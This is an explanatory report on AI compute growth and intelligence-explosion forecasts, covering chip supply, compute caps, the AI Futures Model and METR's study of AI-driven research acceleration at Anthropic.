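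The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales continue at that pace, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to the same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

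| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a leading model (since 2020) | 5-fold | 5 months |
| OpenAI's total compute (2023–2025) | 4-fold | 6 months |
| World stock of AI chips (2025) | 3-fold | 7–8 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter (since 2024) | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

A takeoff forecast with fixed compute holds the leading company's total compute constant, so the second row is the best guide to the growth it leaves out. Training compute can grow faster than total compute only while companies train for longer or use a larger share of their chips for training.

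Growth in raw computing power may also understate growth in the number of AI researchers that chips can run. Li (2026) estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

### Taking a larger share

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The deal moved compute from xAI to Anthropic without changing the world's total.

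Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, the leading companies' compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. They will reach that limit sooner if Google, Meta and xAI also take larger shares.

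They could avoid slowing down if the supply itself grew fourfold a year, but this would be extremely expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to quadruple the compute bought each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI thinks growth on this scale is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy.

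### Money, power and chips

Finance is the most obvious limit in the long run. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and this spending now takes up most of their operating profits. Money may be less of a problem in the short run. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth at the leading companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, which makes it easier to pay for chips.

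Power and construction have kept up so far. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every 10 months. The biggest site, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. But OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implies that the company's power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. Chip production takes even longer to expand, because new factories take years to build.

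Compute growth will slow in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to several projections. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop being worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies added chips faster. OpenAI's 2025 spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028.

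Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of lead times predicted an earlier and more gradual slowdown. If OpenAI's compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, a company would own a trillion dollars' worth of chips around 2030. The analysis estimated that lead times would delay this to around 2035. OpenAI has since expanded faster than the 2.2-fold trend. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The slowdown had therefore not reached OpenAI by 2026, but lead times may matter more as projects get larger.

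None of these projections comes close to fixed compute. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would still add chips every year, and each year's chips would be better than the last. A company that has just tripled its computing power in a year, and that keeps spending at that year's level without retiring any chips, would have 14 times as much after five more years if chips kept improving by 49% a year. It would have nine times as much if they improved by 30%, which is closer to the historical rate. In the long run, its computing power would grow at the rate of chip improvement. The slow growth rate in the previous section, 1.3-fold a year, is therefore roughly what a permanent freeze in spending would produce.

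### How much would a slowdown delay AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and software progress depends only on compute for experiments. Extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. Once growth settles down, this gives:

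growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The exponent γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45. For the return to research, λ/β, they cite an estimate of 0.95 at OpenAI. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. Adding human researchers to the model barely changes this result, reducing the slowdown from 50% to about 45%.

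To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 language models. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. The horizon rose with training compute at a roughly constant rate over about four orders of magnitude, as the model predicts, though it levelled off slightly at the highest amounts of compute. The researchers don't consider this evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

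They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, the date the trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because AI reaches the easier ones before compute growth slows. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer still, with week-long tasks at 50% reliability arriving seven years late instead of two.

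The dates are probably too late. They assume the horizon will keep doubling every seven months, as it did between 2019 and 2025, but Tadepalli puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. Faster progress would also shorten the delays, since AI would pass more milestones before 2028.

The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion by assuming that AI systems add nothing to research effort, which sets *r* from the previous section to zero. But the proportional relationship holds for any *r* below 1, so a lasting halving of compute growth would eventually halve software progress in those cases too. If *r* is above 1, a slowdown in 2028 might come too late to matter.

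### If algorithms drive progress, does compute still matter?

Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. On its own, the claim about algorithmic progress might support fixed-compute forecasts, since better software would have produced most of the gains without more chips.

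The two statements are compatible because companies use compute to find better algorithms. In the formula above, λ/β is the part of the effect that comes through software. When λ/β is 0.95, software accounts for almost half of the growth in time horizons, but that progress depends on growing compute for experiments. A higher return to research would make software account for more than half, but software progress would still depend on growing compute.

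Anthropic's recent acceleration raises the same problem. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for 80% of it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the share falls below 50%. Tadepalli's reasoning is that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, since otherwise they would have more ideas than they could test. In one version of his model, software progress is proportional to:

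(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. Someone who saw only the doubling in speed could easily credit all of it to AI, and so overestimate how much the same AI would speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

### Could AI speed up compute growth?

Human engineers and investors have so far driven the growth described in this section. AI could speed it up through two feedback loops, which *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares with the software loop. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Better chips make AI more capable, and it then designs still better ones. In the chip-production loop, robots build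 and run the factories, so the number of chips grows too.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Room for improvement | Chance that the loop accelerates on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 12 OOMs | About 50% |
| Chip design | Months to adapt factories, then many months to print enough chips | About 6 OOMs | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 5 OOMs on Earth | About 80% |

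Factories can start printing some new chip designs within weeks, but printing enough chips to matter takes longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips was doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to print as many new chips as already existed. A large training run could get enough new chips sooner if it received a larger share of them.

The hardware loops are slower but may have stronger returns. Historically, each doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys, compared with Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 for software. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower hardware figure for AI, though probably still above one, because AI would supply the thinking but not the laboratories. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, unless raw materials run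 short.

The estimates of room for improvement are very rough. Of the six orders of magnitude for chip design, only two are likely with current technology. The rest would require chips to approach Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computation. Chip production could gain another nine orders of magnitude if solar panels in space captured all of the Sun's energy. The probabilities also leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

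Even so, physical limits are too distant to justify a fixed-compute forecast. The eleven orders of magnitude available on Earth would let the world's compute triple every year for 23 years. In the previous section, growth at that rate shortened a 1,700-year forecast to about seven years, and seven years of tripling takes only a little over three orders of magnitude.

In a takeoff lasting a few months, neither hardware loop has time to contribute much. The loops matter most if software progress starts quickly and then stalls. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a software intelligence explosion slows down after about three orders of magnitude, and the hardware loops later drive progress, slowly at first and then extremely fast. A fixed-compute model could describe the first part of this scenario well, but it would then predict a plateau that might last for decades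 because it omits the hardware loops.

### Limiting compute on purpose

Compute could also stop growing because governments or companies decide to limit it. A November 2026 proposal by Dean and Larsen would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. Companies would log how they use their chips and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

| Counts towards the cap | Doesn't count |
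|---|---|
| Training more capable AI | Serving customers |
| Experiments to improve algorithms and data | Checking for misuse |
| Generating or filtering training data | Research that adds almost nothing to capabilities, including some safety research |
| Running AI inside the company for any of these purposes | Idle chips |

Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts towards the cap, and so does any customer use that the company later trains on. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

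The proposal limits one use of compute instead of the total, which makes sense because a limit on the total might hardly slow research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, giving more compute to safety research delays AI capabilities only if that compute comes from capability research, not from customers. Similarly, a company could respond to a limit on its total compute by serving fewer customers instead of doing less research.

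Because the cap is a percentage, it wouldn't hold compute fixed. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company without a cap uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities, so a 15% cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute then tripled every year, the compute used to improve capabilities would return to its original level after about 16 months. To keep it constant, regulators would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year, from 15% to 5% and then to 1.7%.

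*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to a fixed-compute policy. It recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company can use for R&D. Companies could still buy more chips to serve customers, but they couldn't use them to train models or run experiments. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, includes a stricter option, a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their compute for inference. That would leave none for experiments, so even a forecast that assumes fixed compute would predict too much progress.

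Other proposals would not limit compute. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) considers a rule that would let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those at least six months out of date. The rule would hold down the progress multiplier while compute kept growing, so a fixed-compute model would describe it poorly. The post slightly favours compute caps over lags because caps slow progress immediately, but suggests that combining the two would be best.

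A hard cap delays a fast takeoff much more if it cuts existing compute than if it only stops growth. In the previous section's worked example, stopping growth adds about 16 years to the slow case but only about three weeks to the fast one. If the company in the fast case had 4.4 times less compute for research, it would need about 19 months on a fixed stock instead of 4.3, before allowing for its smaller training runs. If that smaller stock tripled every year, as a percentage cap might allow, it would need about 11 months.

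Under a lasting hard cap, the fixed-compute assumption would describe actual policy. An eighteen-year forecast would then estimate when AI would really reach the milestone, provided the cap lasted that long and covered every company and country able to do the research. Both conditions would be hard to meet. Companies could evade a cap by using outside compute or by labelling capability research as something else, though Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. As one model for a more durable policy, they suggest the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even a cap that lasted all ten years would cover only a small part of a seventy-year forecast.

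## What changed when forecasters let compute grow in their models?

Letting compute grow made very slow takeoffs less likely in the AI Futures Project's model. The median takeoff still became slower, because the project also lowered its estimate of how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. In November 2026, evidence from Anthropic led the project to bring its forecasts forward again. But Anthropic's compute was growing too, which makes it hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from AI.

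### Davidson's framework and GATE

Forecasters had built models with growing compute before the AI Futures Project did. Tom Davidson published his "compute-centric framework" in 2023, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers explore it online. Epoch AI released an economic model, GATE, in 2025.

Both models use the human brain as a guide to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do every cognitive task. They divide software and hardware research into many tasks, then estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, algorithms and chips improve faster.

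In Davidson's model, the user sets the path of spending on AI, which rises faster once AI is useful enough to attract heavy investment. GATE instead calculates how much investment would be best for the whole economy, and the extra output from AI can pay for more chips.

Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

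Both models keep running after AI has automated all AI research, but the AI Futures Project points out that neither model's creators claim it describes this period well. One likely reason is that both measure AI's ability by the share of tasks it can do, which can't rise above 100%. In both models, an AI that chooses experiments far better than any human would count only as more labour.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

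The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, covers the period from the present to superintelligence. It uses the same equations throughout, but different things limit progress at each stage.

| Stage | Ends with | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated coder (AC) | Growth in compute and staff, and AI's help with coding |
| 2 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | How much automated coding speeds up experiments, and how quickly AI's research taste improves |
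| 3 | Artificial superintelligence (ASI), then the limits of intelligence | Whether better taste outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and how fast compute grows |

For Stage 1, the original version extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an AC would need. It then simulated how quickly a company would get there. In Stages 2 and 3, progress depends mainly on research effort:

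research effort = experiment throughput × research taste

Experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work the company gets done, depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. Once AI has better taste than some of the human researchers, it replaces them, and the company's average taste rises.

Automated coding raises throughput less and less as experiment compute becomes scarce. Thomas Kwa, who simplified the model for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), gives the original's median setting for how well labour can replace compute, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. At that elasticity, if the two inputs start with equal weight, a million times more coding labour with fixed compute would raise throughput only about 46-fold.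 With Davidson and Houlden's elasticity of 1, throughput would rise 1,000-fold.

Better research taste avoids this bottleneck because it makes each experiment more valuable without requiring more experiments. The AI Futures Model can therefore produce an intelligence explosion even when the elasticity is below 1, a result that Whitfill and Wu's equations practically rule out.

The company's research stock is all the research effort it has put in so far. Software improves in proportion to the percentage growth of this stock, so research effort has to keep growing for software to improve at the same rate.

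### Can better taste alone accelerate progress?

The AI Futures Project uses a fixed-compute calculation inside its growing-compute model to test whether better research taste alone could keep accelerating AI progress. The project assumes that AI has fully automated AI research and that the company gets no extra compute or coding labour. If each doubling of the progress multiplier takes less time than the one before, the project calls the result a taste-only singularity. For this calculation, it ignores the limits of intelligence.

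The answer depends on how quickly taste improves and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let k be the percentage by which taste rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, as before. Each doubling of the multiplier takes b times as long as the one before, where:

b = 2^(β/k − 1)

Progress accelerates if k is greater than β, which makes b less than 1. The project's median values are 0.248 for k and 0.315 for β, so b is about 1.2.

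A step-by-step calculation gives the same result. With k at 0.248, taste doubles when effective compute grows about 16-fold. By then, ideas are harder to find, so the same research effort improves software only 41% as fast as before. Doubling taste raises this to 83%. The next 16-fold gain therefore takes 1/0.83 ≈ 1.2 times as long as the last.

The ratio k/β plays the same role as the returns to software R&D (*r*) in simpler models. Here it is 0.79, compared with Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 and 1.56 and 2.77 in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast. But the project's inputs are very uncertain, and in 38% of its simulations, successive doublings get faster.

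Most of the difference from AI 2027 comes from k. The project estimated k from how much more a top researcher learns from each experiment than a median one, and from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on various past measures. The speed of past progress is indirect evidence, because AI may not move through the range of research taste at the same speed.

### How much does growing compute contribute?

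In Kwa's rough, simplified model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth then slows from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058, roughly as in the AI Futures Model. Kwa leaves out research taste and assumes that AI never fully automates AI research, so his model covers only the period leading up to takeoff. In the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032.

Compute growth contributes more to research than automation does in this model. Kwa gives compute between 65% and 88% of the weight in research and gives labour the rest. If AI goes from automating half of all research tasks to 99% of them, each remaining task gets 50 times as much human labour. With values in the middle of Kwa's ranges, that raises research output only 2.3-fold, while three years of compute growth at 2.6-fold a year raises it sevenfold.

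Kwa found that the exact weight on labour hardly affects the date of 99% automation, because compute and labour both grow quickly. If compute were fixed, the weight would matter a great deal, because only automation would increase research output.

The amount of compute per coder also depends on how long automation takes. In simulations that reach 99% automation around 2030, companies have little time to add chips, so the number of AI coders grows much faster than the chip supply and each coder has far less compute than today. In simulations that take until about 2035, the chip supply keeps up, and each coder has about as much compute as now.

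### Why the median slowed and the range narrowed

The AI Futures Project compared its new model with the AI 2027 forecast by measuring the time from superhuman coder (SC) to ASI, using Lifland's settings for both. The new model's median takeoff was slower, and only 38% of its simulations were at least as fast as the old median. (Better taste alone also accelerates progress in 38% of simulations, but the match is a coincidence.) The new model also gives less probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

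The project attributes this narrower range to growing compute. That plausibly explains why slow takeoffs became rarer, since a company whose software progress slows can still improve its AI with more chips. But extra compute can't make fast takeoffs less likely. The project says elsewhere in its comparison that these became rarer mainly because it changed how it estimates whether software progress accelerates.

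To see how the two changes combine, suppose the first doubling of the progress multiplier takes six months and ASI requires ten doublings. The table uses the correction formula given earlier for growing compute, with λ = 1.

| Length of each doubling | Fixed compute | Compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times the one before (AI 2027) | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1.2 times the one before (AI Futures Model) | 13 years | 3.3 years |

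The weaker feedback loop makes takeoff slower whether compute is fixed or growing. Letting compute grow shortens the slow case by almost ten years but the fast case by only about six months. The slow case takes eight times as long as the fast one when compute is fixed, but only three times as long when it grows.

The project's results also suggest that compute partly makes up for the weaker feedback loop. Better taste alone accelerates progress as strongly as in AI 2027 in only 17% of simulations, yet 38% of takeoffs are as fast as the AI 2027 median, so at least a fifth of simulations must have a fast takeoff with a weaker loop. Automated coding explains some of these fast takeoffs, and the models also use different multipliers for the milestones. The project hadn't studied the cause in depth, but "a shallow investigation pointed toward compute increases being the primary factor".

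Compute had the opposite effect on the forecast of when takeoff would begin. With median settings, the date for SC moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change to the timelines model | Effect on the date for SC |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before SC | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and human staff | About 1 year later |
| Including experiment compute as an input to software research | About 1 year later |
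| Other updated settings | About 1 year later |

The earlier timelines model already let compute grow, so adding growth did not speed up the project's timelines forecast. The project lowered its projection of compute growth and stopped treating labour as the only input to software research. A more realistic treatment of compute can therefore delay the start of takeoff while shortening the slowest takeoffs.

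### What the model still leaves out

The AI Futures Project thinks its model still underestimates the chance of a takeoff shorter than ten years. Compute grows in the model, but AI doesn't speed up that growth by improving chip designs, automating chip production or expanding the wider economy. AI-designed chips or automated factories could shorten the wait for more compute if software progress stalls before ASI.

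Lifland adjusted the model's results to allow for this:

| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years in total | 43% | 60% |

Lifland put most of the added probability on takeoffs of one to three years. This is consistent with his reason for adding it, since chip research and production have longer lead times than software and can do more in three years than in one. He also thought that a company with plentiful AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. He expected mistakes in the model to make takeoff look too fast on the whole, but judged that the reasons for expecting a faster takeoff were stronger. He made these adjustments by judgment, without an estimate from the model of how much each omission mattered.

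Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment. In the model, simulations in which AI automates coding early tend to have faster takeoffs, partly because the project assumed that quick progress in coding goes with quick progress in taste. Kokotajlo wondered whether a late start could instead make takeoff extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then. The first AI able to do the research might also use compute very inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvements. A fixed-compute forecast with a set starting date can't include this effect, because a company that automates research in 2035 would begin with far more chips than one that does so in 2027.

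### The forecasts in 2026

The forecasts had become longer during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from 2027 in January to the end of 2029 in August, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published new dates for AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
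|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Forecasts with growing compute still had a long tail. Lifland gave a 10% chance that companies would take more than forty years to automate coding.

The August version of the model could also estimate when AC would arrive from AI companies' revenue or from the speed-up that AI gives coders, not only from METR's time horizon as before. In a simple version of the coding method, the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast in August 2026, that the doubling time was five months, and that AC would need a 20-fold speed-up. Going from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028.

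The same update also simulated training runs. Earlier versions let a company benefit from better software immediately, but in practice it has to train a new model first. Including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely.

In November, the project brought its dates forward after METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

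To update the forecast, the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure. In these, the median date for SAR was February 2027. The date was later if simulations also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because those that fit both figures tended to have slower growth. Simple extrapolations of research taste gave July or September 2027, and other trends gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

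The February date deserves less weight than the broad agreement on 2027 and 2028. It comes from simulations that were unlikely under the model, and these may be unusual in other ways. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. If growing compute explains part of Anthropic's speed-up, filtering the simulations by the full 1.7-fold figure would also overstate how much AI helps.

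### Anthropic's progress: AI or compute?

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports these results:

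| Estimate | Speed of progress since October 2025, compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible |

METR considered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. Unreleased models also affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding the latest internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, while the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

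To separate AI's contribution from that of compute, METR checked whether Anthropic's training compute had started growing faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster compute growth didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

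Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) adds that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

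Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Training compute was still growing at its usual rate, so all the acceleration had to come from software. If software and compute normally contribute equally, software progress must be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. She used a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

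If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and AI increases only labour, then labour has to grow by the square of the software speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as software improves, so Cotra raised the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain from internal models.

This calculation assumes that compute for experiments didn't start growing faster. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic had good reason to give more productive researchers more compute (see the previous section). Even if training compute didn't grow faster, compute for experiments could have. With Tadepalli's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute, tripling software progress would take 7.4 times as much labour if R&D compute stayed on its old path, but only three times as much if R&D compute also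 tripled relative to that path.

His weights also change AI's share of the acceleration. If labour and R&D compute rose together, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect. METR's 80% would then split into 44% for AI and 36% for R&D compute.

If overall progress doubles and 80% of the doubling is due to AI, measured on a multiplicative scale, AI's own contribution is a speed-up of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. With a share of 44%, it would be only 2^0.44 ≈ 1.4. The larger figure may still be a reasonable guide to how fast Anthropic will progress while it can keep adding R&D compute, but a forecast for a fixed stock of chips should use something closer to the smaller one.

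Tadepalli doesn't have Anthropic's figures for R&D compute, so his 44% depends on the company having responded as he expects. If extra compute was too expensive or arrived too slowly, AI would deserve more of the credit. The same uncertainty affects the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, progress has to be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause has to be plausibly AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

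### Google DeepMind's report

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Google and Anthropic may be using AI differently, or one of them may be further ahead. The findings also come from different kinds of study, since METR was an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's data, while Google assessed itself. METR's published estimate is based on a capability index, which can miss abilities that are hard to test.

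Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. He told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, which covered only the first of the four. AI can also save a company a lot of work without speeding up its overall progress, for example if researchers still have to wait for compute to test their ideas. Four releases in five weeks don't show how much faster the underlying technology is improving, since a company can release several versions of the same advance.

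## Which future does a fixed-compute forecast describe?

A fixed-compute forecast estimates how long AI would take to get from one milestone to another, starting on a given date, if only software improved. An estimate of a few months describes a possible future, because a company couldn't add many chips in that time. But if the estimate is several decades, it describes a world in which software progress almost stops and companies still buy no chips. Few people expect that unless governments or companies limit compute on purpose.

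Most fixed-compute forecasts include both fast and slow outcomes in a single range, so readers can easily mistake the slow ones for predictions.

### How readers misinterpret the slow outcomes

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog post about AI 2027, says that the scenario's model predicts "a significant chance" that superintelligence and its effects will not occur before 2100. The forecast gives at least a 10% chance of a date after 2100, but only if OpenBrain gets no new chips for more than seventy years. This condition is easy to miss because Kokotajlo and Lifland state it in the text around their table, while the heading above the dates gives only the March 2027 start of takeoff.

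Even forecasts that let compute grow are unreliable over such long periods. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Its forecasters would not confidently extrapolate METR's time-horizon trend for thirty years. Some of their simulations run past 2050, but they acknowledge that simulations are more likely to diverge from reality the further ahead they run.

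Another mistake is to average the fast and slow outcomes. Suppose a fixed-compute forecast gives a 60% chance that takeoff lasts one year and a 40% chance that it lasts 70. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 70 = 28.6 years, although the forecast gives no chance to any length close to that. The average also depends almost entirely on the slow case, which is the less realistic one. If the slow case took 1,700 years instead of 70, the average would rise to about 680 years, while the median would still be one year.

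AI could still improve quickly even if software can't sustain an explosion by itself. In the model Whitfill and colleagues use, a software intelligence explosion can't happen, but AI still improves in proportion to the growth of compute. Automating research can also make progress much faster without causing further acceleration. Davidson and colleagues would still call this an intelligence explosion if progress became fast enough.

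Progress could also accelerate through hardware. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% if AI and robots also take over chip production. An extra feedback loop can only help, so the 75% and the 90% both include the cases where software alone is enough. If software alone isn't enough, their estimates imply a 25/50 = 50% chance that software and chip design together will be, and a 40/50 = 80% chance that all three loops will be.

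An explosion of this kind would take longer to get going. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, progress just after automation is about as fast as it was in 2020–2024, because new chips and factories take time to build. It then speeds up until effective compute doubles every few months or faster.

### Repairing the forecast

The solution is to keep the short durations and recalculate the long ones with growing compute. The probabilities of the two cases can stay the same, because they describe how software behaves. The table shows the results for the 60/40 example, using the earlier correction formula with λ = 1. It also includes the corrected short duration, which changes little.

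| | Fast case (60%) | Slow case (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | 1 year | 70 years | 29 years |
| Compute grows 1.3-fold a year | 11 months | 11 years | 5 years |
| Compute triples every year | 8 months | 4 years | 2 years |

The median hardly changes, but the 90th percentile falls from seventy years to between four and eleven. That would require the company to have about 19 times its original compute if growth is slow and 78 times if it is fast. Doubt that it could get so many chips is a reason to assume a slower growth rate, but not zero.

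A forecast can treat a lasting freeze on compute as a separate case with its own probability, which was in effect 100% in the original forecast. Suppose the chance of a freeze is 5%, regardless of how software behaves. The chance of a seventy-year takeoff is then 40% × 5% = 2%, and the other 38% moves to the shorter durations. Because the assumption is now explicit, people who think a freeze is more or less likely can change the 5%.

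The original forecast seems to imply a 40% chance of having seventy years to prepare for superintelligence. In the corrected forecast, even the slow case leaves only four to eleven years, unless someone freezes compute.

### Would a later start make takeoff faster?

Kokotajlo and Lifland set the start of takeoff at March 2027. If AI automates coding in 2035 instead, adding eight years to every date may not correct their forecast, because a later start could also change how long takeoff lasts.

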